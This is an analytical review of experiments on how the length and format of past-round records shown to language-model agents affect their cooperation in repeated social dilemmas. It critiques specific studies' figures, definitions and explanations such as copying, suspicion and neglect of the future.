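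| GPT-OSS-120B | 100 → 100 | 75.4 → 4.0 | 92.8 → 12.6 | 92.7 → 7.3 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 100 → 100 | 74.0 → 53.0 | 70.3 → 35.3 | 51.2 → 9.5 |
| Mistral 7B | 96.9 → 85.3 | 74.9 → 50.3 | 25.2 → 16.6 | 37.8 → 34.8 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 92.1 → 20.6 | 43.5 → 5.2 | 42.0 → 2.7 | 28.7 → 3.4 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, five of the seven models cooperated in practically every round at every window length of one round or more. These runs hardly tested whether the models forgive an old defection, because if neither copy of a model defects, a longer record only contains more mutual cooperation.

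GPT-OSS-20B defected in the prisoner's dilemma, and its cooperation fell early, between three and five rounds of history. GPT-OSS-120B kept cooperating in the trust game with longer histories, but its cooperation then fell just as far. Mistral's cooperation in the trust game barely changed after the first few rounds of history.

| Window (rounds) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 40 | 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
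| GPT-OSS-20B, prisoner's dilemma | 47.4 | 99.1 | 92.1 | 84.9 | 36.2 | 23.4 | 16.7 | 12.3 | 20.6 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, trust game | 3.4 | 82.8 | 92.7 | 99.3 | 98.7 | 57.6 | 14.8 | 14.4 | 7.3 |
| Mistral 7B, trust game | 14.5 | 21.8 | 37.8 | 39.2 | 40.2 | 39.3 | 37.6 | 38.3 | 34.8 |

Liu and colleagues conclude that cooperation typically peaks at a window of five rounds or fewer. Adding a short record where there was none usually raises cooperation sharply, as reciprocity would predict, but a single round isn't always enough. Gemma cooperated in 0.0% of public-goods moves with a one-round window and 74.0% with two rounds. In the traveler's dilemma, its cooperation fell from 100% to 70.3% with the same change in window.

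### What the count of 18 includes

Liu and colleagues call a combination of model and game "memory immune" if cooperation stays at 95% or more at every window, and "memory cursed" otherwise. They count 10 immune and 18 cursed combinations. A combination can therefore be labelled cursed because cooperation fell slightly, or because it was never high.

The paper's rates don't quite support its count of ten immune settings. Only one setting reaches 95% cooperation with no past rounds in the prompt, so the count must exclude that window. It must also exclude the one-round window, where Llama 4 Scout cooperated in 0.4% of its traveler's-dilemma moves, although the paper lists that setting as immune. Nine settings qualify at windows of two or more rounds. The tenth, Qwen in the trust game, fell to 94.1%, 92.0% and 90.2% at windows of 3, 5 and 10 rounds, then returned to about 99% at longer windows.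 That is hardly a decline either, so the error doesn't change the overall picture.

All 18 cursed settings had lower cooperation at 80 rounds than at two. In 15 of them, cooperation fell by more than 20 percentage points. The other three settings all used Mistral 7B, whose cooperation fell by about 12 points in the prisoner's dilemma, 9 in the traveler's dilemma and 3 in the trust game. The headline count of declines is fair, but the paper's description of all 18 as severe is wrong for these three.

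The paper's definition of cooperation matters more in the traveler's dilemma. Only the highest claim, 5, counts as cooperative, so a claim of 4 counts as uncooperative, just as a claim of 2 does. Qwen's cooperation rate fell from 88.9% to 8.0%, but its average payoff fell only from 4.85 to 3.97 points. A pair's average payoff equals the lower of its two claims, because the bonus and the penalty cancel out. Qwen's copies must therefore have settled on claims of 4, which earn well above the 2 points of full defection. With a one-round window, Llama 4 Scout cooperated 0.4% of the time and averaged 4.00 points, so its copies also settled on claims of 4.

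Some averages also combine runs that ended very differently. GPT-OSS-120B's cooperation rate in the traveler's dilemma at 40 rounds averaged 34.2% over three runs, with a standard deviation of 46.6 points. This is consistent with almost full cooperation in one run and almost none in the other two. The early rounds apparently determined each run's outcome, and three runs are too few to estimate how often each outcome occurs.

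The games almost certainly all ran for 500 rounds, although the paper says that each game continued with probability 0.99 after every round, up to a maximum of 500. Under that rule, hardly any games would have reached round 500. But the paper reports about 378,000 pieces of reasoning, which matches 7 models × 4 games × 9 windows × 3 runs × 500 rounds.

An 80-round window takes 80 rounds to fill, and fewer than half of the games would have lasted that long if they had ended at random. In a 500-round game, the agents play 420 rounds with a full window, so the averages mostly describe play late in very long games.

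Liu and colleagues also report payoffs that weight each round by the chance of reaching it at δ = 0.99, which is closer to the game they described to the agents. The weighted payoffs fall less than the plain averages as the window grows, but the decline is still large. For GPT-OSS-20B in the prisoner's dilemma, where mutual cooperation pays 200 points and mutual defection 100, the plain average falls from 189 to 114 as the window grows from 2 to 80 rounds, and the weighted average falls from 193 to 134. Gemma's trust-game payoffs fall from 8.59 to 5.19 without weights and from 8.79 to 6.32 with them.

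### A constant defector and small changes of window

Fontana and colleagues found the opposite effect, but in a case where cooperating was a mistake. To decide how many past rounds to show their models, they matched each one with a program that always defects. Cooperating against this program earns 0 points and defecting earns 1, so a player that has worked out what it is facing should defect from then on.

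Llama 2 started defecting within about 5 to 10 rounds, whether it saw the last ten rounds or the full record. With the ten-round window, it kept defecting until the end of the 100-round game. With the full record, it soon began to cooperate again, and after round 50 it cooperated almost every time. Whenever it cooperated, it scored one point less than it would have by defecting. Fontana and colleagues suspect that Llama 2 leans towards cooperation and makes poor use of long prompts.

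The window size did not change how Llama 3 or GPT-3.5 behaved. Llama 3 kept defecting even with the full record, while GPT-3.5 moved towards defection much more slowly. Fontana and colleagues then used a ten-round window for all three models in their other games because it had given the expected result for Llama 2.

Tewolde and colleagues made smaller changes, comparing windows of 2, 3 and 4 rounds. In the prisoner's dilemma with the same partner throughout, the length of the window made little difference to their six models, as did changing δ. They note that the window result agrees with Fontana and colleagues, and the δ result with a 2026 study of five models by Pal and colleagues.

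When agents met a new partner in every round, they cooperated more if the prompt contained fewer past rounds. They also cooperated more when δ was lower, which is odd, because a player with fewer rounds ahead has less reason to protect its reputation. Tewolde and colleagues suggest that the models don't handle long histories well, and cite a paper by Liu and colleagues that shares authors with their own. This can't explain the effect of δ, because changing δ changes only one number in the prompt, not the length of the history.

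### A crowd in which agents can move away

In one experiment, remembering even one past round eliminated most cooperation. Hishiki, Arita and Suzuki (2026), in *How Memory Can Affect Collective and Cooperative Behaviors*, placed 100 agents running Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash on a flat, square world whose opposite edges join. At each step, every agent chose to cooperate or defect with all neighbours within a fixed radius, and could walk a short distance. Closer neighbours counted for more in its payoff. Each agent had random scores on the "Big Five" personality traits and a record of its last 0 to 3 meetings with each neighbour. The researchers ran ten trials of 500 steps for each record length.

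| Rounds remembered per neighbour | Cooperation rate | Average number of neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 17.6 |
| 1 | 26% | 3.8 |
| 2 | 14% | 2.7 |
| 3 | 8% | 2.5 |

Agents with no record of past rounds gathered in one large cooperative cluster. With one remembered round, clusters repeatedly formed and collapsed, and with three, the agents scattered and defected. 100 agents placed at random would average about 3.1 neighbours each, and agents with two or three remembered rounds had slightly fewer. The payoffs help to explain the scattering. Mutual defection earned −1, so an agent surrounded by defectors did better alone.

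In this study, the prompt always listed each neighbour's current move, so even an agent with "no memory" could respond to who was cooperating now. This condition therefore differs from an empty record in the other studies. It already worked much like k = 1, and the first remembered round gave the agent information beyond that.

The record also included many defections from the start, since on average half of the agents defected on their first move. The program also flipped each agent's chosen move with a 3% chance at every step. In a cluster with 17.6 neighbours, at least one neighbour's move flips in about four steps out of ten. An agent that wants to punish a defector must also defect on everyone else nearby, as in a public-goods game. Longer records would thus give agents many more reasons to defect without letting them punish only the defectors.

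Hishiki and colleagues repeated the experiment without assigning personalities. Memory still had an effect, but the agents broadly maintained cooperation, which the researchers attribute to Gemini's own cooperative leaning. The collapse to 8% therefore applies to agents assigned varied personalities, some of them anxious or disagreeable, and not to Gemini 2.0 Flash in general.

### People with records of up to four rounds

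Experimenters can't normally shorten what people remember, but Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2021) got around this in *Limited memory optimizes cooperation in social dilemma experiments*. They put 368 university students into groups of eight to play 150 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0. The program paired players at random in every round and hid their identities, so their own memory of earlier rounds was no help. Each player saw only the moves that the pair had made in their last L meetings, with L fixed between 0 and 4 for each group.

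Cooperation started at about 50% and dipped in every group. It kept falling, to about 10%, when the prompt contained no past rounds, but recovered to above 50% when it contained any. Over the last 70 rounds, cooperation was highest, at around 60%, with two past rounds in the prompt (L = 2), significantly higher than with none or four.

Ma and colleagues describe 70–80% of their subjects as conditional cooperators, who cooperate if the partner cooperated in more than half of the visible rounds. This is close to the majority rule above, but it treats ties differently. With two visible rounds and one defection, the partner has cooperated exactly half the time, so a player who followed the rule strictly would defect. Two such players would defect forever after a single mistaken defection. The real subjects did not follow the rule this strictly, since they cooperated most at L = 2. Their chance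 of cooperating rose with how often the partner had cooperated, without a sharp switch at one half.

To explain the peak, Ma and colleagues combine two effects. If the partner cooperated in n of the last L meetings, a conditional cooperator facing another one cooperates with probability

(n/L)^(αL) × (1 − σ^L),

with fitted values α = 0.097 and σ = 0.30. The second factor covers the temptation to defect on a partner with a clean record. It rises from 0.70 at L = 1 to 0.91 at L = 2 and 0.99 at L = 4, so a longer run of good behaviour makes mutual cooperation more stable. The first factor covers the response to past defections. For a partner who cooperated half the time, it falls from 0.87 at L = 2 to 0.76 at L = 4, so the same share of defections does more damage in a longer record. Stability gains most from the first two rounds, and after that the damage from old defections outweighs it.

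Liu and colleagues cite this experiment as evidence that excessively long memory reduces human cooperation. But the longest record was four rounds, within the range where their models mostly cooperated best, and people with four rounds still cooperated far more than people with none. The experiment shows a mild peak at a short window. It did not test people with 80 rounds, so the model's prediction that cooperation keeps falling is an extrapolation.

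### Why the studies disagree

Much of the disagreement between studies comes from the range of windows they test. In the 18 settings where Liu and colleagues found a decline in cooperation, it fell by an average of 42 percentage points between windows of 2 and 80 rounds. Only 4 of those points came between windows of 2 and 3 rounds, and 14 between 2 and 5. An experiment that tests windows of 2, 3 and 4, as CoopEval did, would miss most of the effect even with the same models and games. The full record of a ten-round game is also short by this standard, since it never holds more than nine rounds.

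The effect also depends on the game. Cooperation declined in 2 of 7 settings in the prisoner's dilemma, compared with 16 of 21 in the other three games. CoopEval varied the window only in the prisoner's dilemma, so its flat result agrees with what Liu and colleagues found there for most models. Models that cooperate from the first round onward produce a record with no defections, however long it is. In the public-goods game and the traveler's dilemma, several of CoopEval's models defected in the first round, so the record contained defections before any reciprocity could begin.

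How much an agent can learn from a longer record depends on its opponent. Against a constant defector, the agent learns nothing from round 60 that it hadn't learned by round 10, so any change in its behaviour is a failure to use the record. Two copies of one model react to each other, and when both have long windows, a defection by either stays in both prompts for longer. In the crowd studied by Hishiki and colleagues, an agent's record also includes defections by many neighbours at once. A result from one of these settings is weak evidence about the others.

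Models also differ a great deal with the record held fixed. When Affonso gave 25 models the same prompts with the full record, their cooperation rates ranged from 1.5% to 71.5%. In the prisoner's dilemma, Anthropic's models all fell between 69% and 72%, while Google's ranged from 8% to 57%. A model's robustness can also depend on the game. GPT-OSS-120B cooperated every time in the prisoner's dilemma at every window of one round or more, but almost stopped cooperating in the trust game.

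The 80-round test used mostly small models, and none was among the strongest available when the paper appeared in May 2026. CoopEval tested stronger models but stopped at four rounds. It is therefore unknown whether the most capable models keep cooperating when their prompt contains 80 rounds, including some defections. The prisoner's dilemma between two copies of one model is probably the least informative setting for testing this.

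## Why longer records can lower cooperation

Longer records lower cooperation mainly because of what they contain, rather than their length. Liu and colleagues kept 80 rounds in the prompt but replaced most of them with invented mutual cooperation. All five models then cooperated more, and three cooperated in more than 80% of their moves. The reason old defections lower cooperation is less clear. The models might copy the moves they see, distrust a partner with a bad past, or neglect later payoffs, and the experiments only partly separate these possibilities.

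### Four explanations

One possible cause is that the models read long text badly. A model may miss or confuse facts in a record of 80 rounds that it would get right in a record of two. If so, cooperation should fall as the record grows, even if every round in it was cooperative.

Another possible explanation is that the model copies earlier moves. A prompt that lists the same move 80 times may make that move more likely to come next. A model that copies would extend a run of cooperation as readily as a run of defection. Copying doesn't require judging the partner, so it should also happen when the model gives its move without reasoning first.

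A model might instead become suspicious and keep treating its partner as hostile as long as an old defection stays in the prompt. If so, its suspicion should depend more on the partner's defections than on its own, and its reasoning should mention risk and betrayal more often as the window grows.

The last possibility is that the past crowds out the future. In the prisoner's dilemma of Liu and colleagues, mutual cooperation pays 200 points, mutual defection 100, and a lone cooperator gets 0. Suppose two agents are stuck in mutual defection and one of them cooperates twice in a row to see whether the other responds. If the partner always defects, this costs about 200 points. If the partner plays tit-for-tat, it costs 100 points once and then gains 100 points in every later round, which at δ = 0.99 is worth

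100 × 0.99/0.01 = 9,900 points.

Cooperation is worth trying if there is even a 2% chance that the partner plays tit-for-tat. An agent that defects for hundreds of rounds either acts as if its partner will never cooperate or gives little weight to later rounds.

| Explanation | If invented cooperation replaces old rounds | Words in the reasoning as the window grows | If the model doesn't reason |
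|---|---|---|---|
| Poor reading | No recovery | No clear prediction | Decline remains |
| Copying | Recovery | No clear prediction | Decline remains, if there are defections to copy |
| Suspicion | Recovery | More about risk and betrayal | Decline probably shrinks |
| Neglect of the future | Recovery only if old defections caused the neglect | Less about later rounds | No clear prediction |

### Replacing old rounds with invented cooperation

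Liu and colleagues ran the replacement test in the trust game. The prompt always held 80 rounds, but only the most recent X were real. The program filled the earlier places with made-up rounds in which both agents cooperated and earned 10 points each. Each setting had three runs of 500 rounds. The table gives cooperation rates in percent, with the ordinary two-round window for comparison.

| Model | 80 real rounds | 40 invented, 40 real | 60 invented, 20 real | 78 invented, 2 real | Two-round window |
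|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 6.9 | 31.6 | 53.8 | 97.4 | 50.8 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 2.2 | 11.6 | 45.6 | 87.9 | 45.0 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 9.5 | 10.6 | 24.8 | 84.0 | 51.2 |
| Mistral 7B | 34.8 | 28.5 | 29.8 | 45.4 | 37.8 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 3.4 | 13.5 | 18.4 | 36.3 | 28.7 |

Cooperation recovered even though the record was just as long, so poor reading of long records can't be the whole explanation. It may still contribute, because 78 identical rounds are easier to read than 78 real ones.

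All five models also cooperated more when the prompt showed two real rounds plus 78 invented rounds of cooperation than when it showed only two real rounds. Removing old defections can't explain this difference, because both prompts left them out. The invented cooperation must have raised the models' cooperation, either because they copied the earlier moves or because they trusted a partner with a long record of cooperating.

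The numbers do rule out the simplest kind of copying, in which a model cooperates as often as the moves in its prompt do. Let s be the share of invented rounds and c the model's cooperation rate. The share of cooperative moves in the prompt is then s + (1 − s)c, and a model that matched it would settle where

c = s + (1 − s)c, which gives c = 1 for any s above 0.

The program adds the invented cooperation to the record again every round, so a model that copied in this way would drift towards full cooperation. With half of the record invented, the models cooperated in only 11–32% of their moves. With 78 invented rounds, about 98% of the moves GPT-OSS-20B saw were cooperative, yet it defected most of the time. Copying can explain these results only if models give much more weight to recent rounds or also have a separate tendency to defect.

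A second version of the test, in the traveler's dilemma, mixed invented defections with invented cooperation in proportions based on the original play. With two real rounds, GPT-OSS-20B made the cooperative claim in 41.8% of its moves when all the invented rounds were cooperative and in 3.1% when they were mixed. For Mistral, the rates were 52.4% and 28.8%. Gemma barely changed, from 99.0% to 94.5%. Both Llama models stayed near 100%, but they had also cooperated almost every time in the original runs. If the program used each model's own proportions, their invented records contained hardly any defections, and the result would be weak evidence for Liu and colleagues' interpretation that these models resist bad records.

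The replacement changed both players' moves at once, so it can't separate copying from reasoned distrust. Changing only one player's moves would help. Distrust should depend on what the partner did, so it should not arise from a record in which the partner always cooperated and the agent often defected. An agent that copies its own earlier moves would keep defecting when given that record.

### Pairing short and long windows

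Liu and colleagues also let agents with different windows play each other. In the trust game, one agent saw the last two rounds and the other the last 80. The table gives cooperation rates in percent.

| Model | Both see 2 rounds | Mixed pair: 2-round agent | Mixed pair: 80-round agent | Both see 80 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 52.1 | 32.2 | 12.9 | 6.1 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 45.2 | 32.3 | 4.2 | 2.0 |
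| Gemma 3 12B | 51.2 | 38.0 | 17.7 | 9.5 |
| Mistral 7B | 37.8 | 40.7 | 30.5 | 34.8 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 28.7 | 22.3 | 5.3 | 3.4 |

Both agents in a mixed pair are copies of one model and play the same rounds, so the difference between them should come from how much of the record each one is given.

This inference is valid only if both players face the same payoffs. In CoopEval's trust game they don't, because only the second player gains by defecting on a cooperator. If the 80-round agent was always the second player, that could explain the gap. But the reported payoffs suggest that the game was symmetric. Qwen's copies averaged 10.03 points per round with an 80-round window, and the version with two roles can't average more than 10. The figures fit a game in which a lone defector earns 20 points and a lone cooperator earns 2. Two agents who took turns defecting would then each average 11 points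 per round, more than the 10 from steady cooperation, so a low cooperation rate in this game is not always a sign of failure.

Liu and colleagues call the 80-round agents "grudge-holders", but their moves fit exploitation equally well. With those payoffs, the 80-round Llama 4 agent earned about 9 points per round and its partner about 4. The 80-round agent earned nearly as much as it would have from steady cooperation, while its partner kept offering cooperation at a loss. An agent with a long record of such offers has good evidence that defecting is safe.

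The three-player public-goods game gave mixed results. GPT-OSS-20B behaved as Liu and colleagues describe. Its groups cooperated in 47% of moves when all three agents saw two past rounds, 28% when one agent saw 80, and 16% when two agents did. In groups with two 80-round agents, the agent that saw two rounds contributed in 38% of rounds and the other two in 5%. Mistral showed a weaker form of the same pattern.

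Llama 4 Scout did not fit this pattern. Its mixed groups cooperated in 89–90% of moves, compared with 83% when everyone saw two rounds and 46% when everyone saw 80. One agent with a short window seems to have been enough to keep the group cooperating, although the runs with three 80-round agents varied widely. Llama 3.3 contributed almost every time in every group. The claim that one long-memory agent spreads distrust through a group therefore clearly holds for two of the five models.

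### Counting words in the reasoning

Liu and colleagues counted words from two lists in what the models wrote before each move, to see how the reasoning changed. The defensive list includes "risk", "betray", "punish" and "suspicious", and the cooperative list includes "trust", "mutual", "fair" and "forgive". The table gives frequencies per 1,000 words at windows of 2 and 80 rounds. The last column gives the average cooperation rate over the four games.

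| Model | Defensive words | Cooperative words | Average cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 11.2 → 10.7 | 42.0 → 37.9 | 88% → 77% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 11.5 → 12.3 | 30.4 → 28.3 | 82% → 62% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 17.5 → 16.9 | 23.8 → 19.1 | 74% → 49% |
| Mistral 7B | 9.9 → 9.4 | 16.8 → 10.7 | 59% → 47% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 14.4 → 12.9 | 35.6 → 15.3 | 52% → 8% |

Defensive words stayed about as common, while cooperative words became rarer for all five models. Liu and colleagues conclude that the models lose their cooperative intent rather than become more paranoid. This is evidence against a simple version of the suspicion explanation, but three problems limit its strength.

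First, the drop in a model's use of cooperative words is only loosely related to the drop in its cooperation. Mistral used 36% fewer cooperative words and its cooperation fell by 12 points, while Llama 4 used only 7% fewer and its cooperation fell by 20 points.

The lists also count words used in other senses. "Optimal" and "beneficial" count as cooperative, so a model that calls defection optimal adds to the cooperative total. "Defect" counts as defensive even when a model is only naming one of its two options.

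The third problem is that defecting may lead a model to use fewer cooperative words, rather than the reverse. A model that has settled on defection has less reason to write about mutual benefit. In one example from late in a game, GPT-OSS-20B only restated the previous round, in which all three players had defected, and defected again. Reasoning like that contains few words from either list, and it looks more like copying than distrust or a loss of interest in the future.

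Liu and colleagues used a second pair of lists to measure forward-looking reasoning, and it has a similar flaw. At 80 rounds, forward-looking words made up 50% of the matches in the 10 settings where cooperation held and 34% in the other 18. But the forward-looking list includes "maintain cooperat", "continue cooperat" and "mutual cooperat", which an agent will naturally write when it explains a decision to cooperate. The two groups of settings would differ on this measure even if no agent in either group thought about the future.

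A model's written reasoning can also omit ideas that affect its move. *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (2026) examined the internal activity of a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model as it played the prisoner's dilemma and found traces of ideas, such as fear of exploitation or punishment, that were missing from its text. A steady count of defensive words therefore doesn't prove that a model's suspicion stayed the same.

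### Removing the reasoning

Liu and colleagues then repeated the experiment with a prompt that told the models to output only a move. In the trust game with 80 rounds of history, Llama 3.3's cooperation rose from 6.9% to 100%. In the traveler's dilemma, Qwen's rose from 8.0% to 85.2% and Gemma's from 35.3% to 100%.

These figures exaggerate the typical effect, because Liu and colleagues picked the game with the largest drop for each model. When Llama 3.3 saw just two rounds, it cooperated in 50.8% of its trust-game moves with reasoning and 100% without, so about half of the 93-point gap was already there. In the full results at 80 rounds, removing the reasoning raised cooperation in 17 of the 28 combinations of model and game, made no difference in 7 and lowered it in 4. In one of those 4, Gemma's contributions in the public-goods game fell from 53% to zero.

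The change in cooperation between short and long windows is the relevant measure of whether reasoning drives the decline. Averaged over the four games, this change looks very different for the two GPT-OSS models than for the other five models.

| Models | With reasoning, 2 → 80 rounds | Told to give only a move, 2 → 80 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B and GPT-OSS-120B | 71% → 19% | 74% → 25% |
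| The other five models | 80% → 62% | 76% → 75% |

For the other five models, the average decline almost disappears. Some of this is luck, because Llama 4's cooperation rate in the traveler's dilemma jumped in the 80-round runs. Its cooperation still fell by about 30 points in the public-goods and trust games. The GPT-OSS models declined about as much as before. They are reasoning models, so the instruction may have removed their explanations without stopping the reasoning. If so, the results for both groups suggest that reasoning accounts for a large part of the decline.

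(The no-reasoning results at a window of three rounds look unreliable. Gemma's public-goods rate is 0% at two rounds, 79.2% at three and 0% again at five, and several other models also jump to about their with-reasoning values at three rounds only. Some of those runs may have used the wrong prompt. The averages above don't include them.)

A model can copy past moves without reasoning, but it can copy a defection only if the record contains one. Without reasoning, Llama 3.3 cooperated in every round of the trust game, so its record never contained a defection. Reasoning may produce the first defections, and copying may then continue them. Researchers could test this by giving a model that doesn't reason a long record of defections and seeing whether it continues them.

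Reasoning can lower cooperation even when there is no record of past rounds. Li and Shirado had GPT-4o play a single round of a public-goods game, with and without a chain of thought that split the decision into steps. Cooperation was 96% without the steps and 33% with 15 of them. Asking the model to reconsider its first answer cut cooperation by about 58%. GPT-4o wrote the steps itself, and in one example the last step was to make sure that the choice served its own interest, which pushes towards defection whatever happened in earlier rounds.

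A general effect of reasoning may therefore explain part of what Liu and colleagues measured. It can't explain all of it, because reasoning made little difference to average cooperation at two rounds and a large difference at 80.

### Training a model to think ahead

Liu and colleagues also tried to change the reasoning itself. They took 12,000 pieces of reasoning that six models had written in the public-goods game and had Llama 3.3 score each one for how much it looked ahead, how coherent it was and how closely it referred to the history. Further filters left 1,843. They trained Mistral 7B on 1,751 of these with LoRA, a method that adds a small set of new weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. Mistral then played all four games. The table gives cooperation rates in percent at windows of 2 and 80 rounds.

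| Game | Cooperative label | Original Mistral | Fine-tuned Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods (source of the training data) | A0 | 74.9 → 50.3 | 99.9 → 99.9 |
| Prisoner's dilemma | A0 | 96.9 → 85.3 | 100 → 100 |
| Trust game | A0 | 37.8 → 34.8 | 92.1 → 100 |
| Traveler's dilemma | A3 | 25.2 → 16.6 | 71.0 → 95.9 |

The gains are large, and the model scored about as well as before on general tests of mathematics, knowledge and coding. Liu and colleagues take this as evidence that forward-looking reasoning keeps long records from lowering cooperation, but a simpler explanation is that Mistral learned to cooperate.

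The reasoning was selected without regard to the model's move, but 98% of it ended in cooperation. Mistral's training data would have included only about 35 examples of thinking ahead and then defecting. Mistral could have learned to think ahead, to cooperate, or both, and the training data can't show which.

The transfer to other games is also less impressive than it looks, because a model that had only learned to answer A0 would cooperate fully in the prisoner's dilemma and the trust game. The appendix with the rules lists A0 as the cooperative move in both, as in the training data, although the main text says that the labels in the prisoner's dilemma never appeared in training.

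The traveler's dilemma tests whether the fine-tuned model learned only a label, because A0 there is the lowest claim, or full defection, and A3 is the cooperative one. The model mostly chose A3, so it learned more than a label, but it may still have learned to pick whichever move is best for everyone. The results were also less stable in this game. Liu and colleagues ran eight games per window, and at windows of 5, 20 and 40 rounds, one or two of the eight fell into undercutting.

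The fine-tuned model cooperated more at every window length. With a two-round window, its cooperation rate in the trust game rose from 37.8% to 92.1%. This looks more like a general shift towards cooperation than a fix for how the model responds to long records. Mistral was also an odd choice for the test, because its cooperation had fallen only slightly with longer windows in three of the four games.

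All of these games were between copies of the same model, so they can't show whether the fine-tuned Mistral would still retaliate against a defector. Pairing it with a partner who never cooperates would help distinguish an agent that weighs future payoffs, which would stop cooperating, from an unconditional cooperator. Training a second copy on cooperative reasoning that doesn't look ahead would help test whether the forward-looking style causes the cooperation. If that copy cooperated just as much, the style would not be the cause.

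### Which explanations survive

Other kinds of task also provide evidence of copying, but mostly in very small models. Gumaan (2026), in *Feedback That Backfires in Games*, tested eight models with up to 1.7 billion parameters on Sokoban, Connect Four and Othello. Once the prompt recorded a move and a message that it had failed, that move became more likely than before the attempt, on average by a factor of about four per token. The effect was almost the same with a neutral message, so recording the move mattered much more than reporting its failure.

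The effect was clear in only four of the eight models and reversed in one. It also applied to illegal moves but not to legal moves that led to a loss. Defecting in a repeated game is a legal move that can turn out badly, so Gumaan's results give little evidence that models copy past defections. The smallest model Liu and colleagues tested was also about four times larger than Gumaan's largest.

Other studies examine situations closer to a long record of defections. Gumaan describes a 2025 study by Schmied and colleagues in which agents in simple choice games and tic-tac-toe tended to repeat whichever action was most frequent in their context. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026), a paper on small agents that use software tools, cites a 2022 result that a sentence becomes more likely each time it appears in the context. A longer window holds more repetitions, which could explain why length matters.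 *DeLoop* (2026) found that agents on long tasks kept repeating actions even when summaries preserved what they had already done, which suggests that copying exact text is not the only cause of repetition.

The idea that longer records make a model suspicious holds up best if suspicion means misjudging the partner. *Tracking Representations* ran a model through 250 games of 30 rounds, 50 against each of five scripted opponents, with the last ten rounds in the prompt. After each sentence of the model's reasoning, the researchers measured which opponent it thought it was facing and which move it was likely to make. Its belief about the opponent usually changed before its likely move did.

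As mutual defections filled the window, the model increasingly misidentified tit-for-tat as an opponent that always defects, and the model's probability of defecting then rose above 50%. In 94.6% of the tit-for-tat rounds where its final answer was the wrong opponent, it had identified the right one earlier in the same reasoning.

The mistake is understandable because ten rounds of mutual defection look the same whether the opponent plays tit-for-tat or always defects. Such a record doesn't justify growing confidence in either belief, but the model expressed confusion less often as the games went on, whether or not it was right.

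The researchers did not vary the length of the window, so their result doesn't show that longer records make the mistake more common. At first a longer window should help, because it still shows how the partner behaved before the breakdown. Once 80 rounds of mutual defection fill the window, that evidence is gone, and the agent would have to cooperate again to learn anything new.

Hishiki and colleagues also offer some support for the suspicion explanation. Their agents wrote more negatively about their memories as the record grew from one to three rounds per neighbour, even early in the runs. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, the count of defensive words stayed level. But many of Hishiki's agents met defectors from the start, and some had anxious personalities, so both their records and their personalities encouraged negative text.

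Poor reading of long records is not the main reason cooperation fell, at least in the trust game, because cooperation recovered while the records stayed the same length. Poor reading may still contribute to misjudging the partner. When the opponent was hard to identify, the model in *Tracking Representations* spent about half of its reasoning going over past rounds and doubting its conclusions, so it reached other steps late.

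Neglect of the future is the hardest explanation to confirm because it may only be a consequence of the others. An agent convinced that its partner always defects has nothing to gain from later cooperation, so it has no reason to write about it. The fall in forward-looking words would then result from that belief rather than separately cause the lower cooperation.

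## Full logs, summaries and altered records

Experimenters can present the same past rounds as a list, a table, totals or a few sentences. The format usually matters little as long as every round stays in the prompt. In a 2026 audit of four models, most such changes shifted cooperation by less than 10 percentage points, but rewriting a description of the player as bullet points shifted one model's cooperation by 76 points. Replacing the list of rounds with a summary is riskier, because the summary can omit facts that simple strategies need.

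### The same ten rounds in three forms

Agents in these experiments get one of four kinds of record. A full log lists every move in order. Some experimenters add running totals of moves and points to the log. Others replace the log with a summary, which either a program computes or a language model writes. A few delete or falsify part of the record.

Suppose that two players cooperate for eight rounds. The other player defects in round 9, and you retaliate in round 10 while the other returns to cooperation. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the first three forms might read:

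> **Full log.** Round 1: you C, other C. Round 2: you C, other C. Round 3: you C, other C. Round 4: you C, other C. Round 5: you C, other C. Round 6: you C, other C. Round 7: you C, other C. Round 8: you C, other C. Round 9: you C, other D. Round 10: you D, other C.

> **Log with totals.** This version repeats the same ten entries and then adds, "You cooperated 9 times and defected once. The other player cooperated 9 times and defected once. You have 29 points and the other player has 29."

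> **Summary.** You cooperated 9 times and defected once. The other player cooperated 9 times and defected once. You have 29 points and the other player has 29.

The full log records every move but not the players' reasons, and an agent has to count to get totals. Adding totals to the log removes that step and keeps the same information.

The summary leaves out the order of the moves, so an agent can't tell who defected first or whether the defections were recent. The same totals fit a game in which the agent defected in round 1, the other player retaliated in round 2, and both then cooperated for eight rounds. The two defections must have come in different rounds, since each player would otherwise have 28 points, and there are 90 ways to place them. The other player defected first in 45 of these, and its defection came in the latest round in 9.

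The missing order matters to some strategies and not to others:

| Strategy | What it needs to know | Can an agent play it from the totals? |
|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat | The other player's last move | No |
| Win-stay lose-shift | The outcome of the last round | No |
| Grim trigger | Whether the other player ever defected | Yes |
| Majority rule over the whole game | How often the other player defected | Yes |

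An agent that sees only totals can hold a permanent grudge or judge a partner by its average, but it can't retaliate once and then forgive. Averages also change slowly. After 99 rounds of cooperation and a defection in round 100, the partner's cooperation rate is still 99%.

A written summary can avoid this problem by keeping the order and timing of events, as in "The other player broke a long run of cooperation in round 9, you retaliated, and it then cooperated again." But the writer decides what to keep and may add an interpretation. If the writer calls the other player's mistake a betrayal, the agent reads about a betrayal in every later prompt and has no log to check it against.

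### Can the models read a log?

Fontana and colleagues tested this before they ran their games. They put three groups of questions to each model:

- **Rules:** the lowest and highest payoff in a round, the allowed moves, and the payoff for a given pair of moves.
- **Past rounds:** the number of the current round, what a given player did in a given round, and how many points that player earned in it.
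- **Totals:** how often a player had chosen each move, and how many points it had so far.

They asked these questions in every round of three 100-round games against an opponent who moved at random. The questions about past rounds covered every earlier round. Accuracy was mostly between 0.8 and 1.0 for Llama 2, Llama 3 and GPT-3.5.

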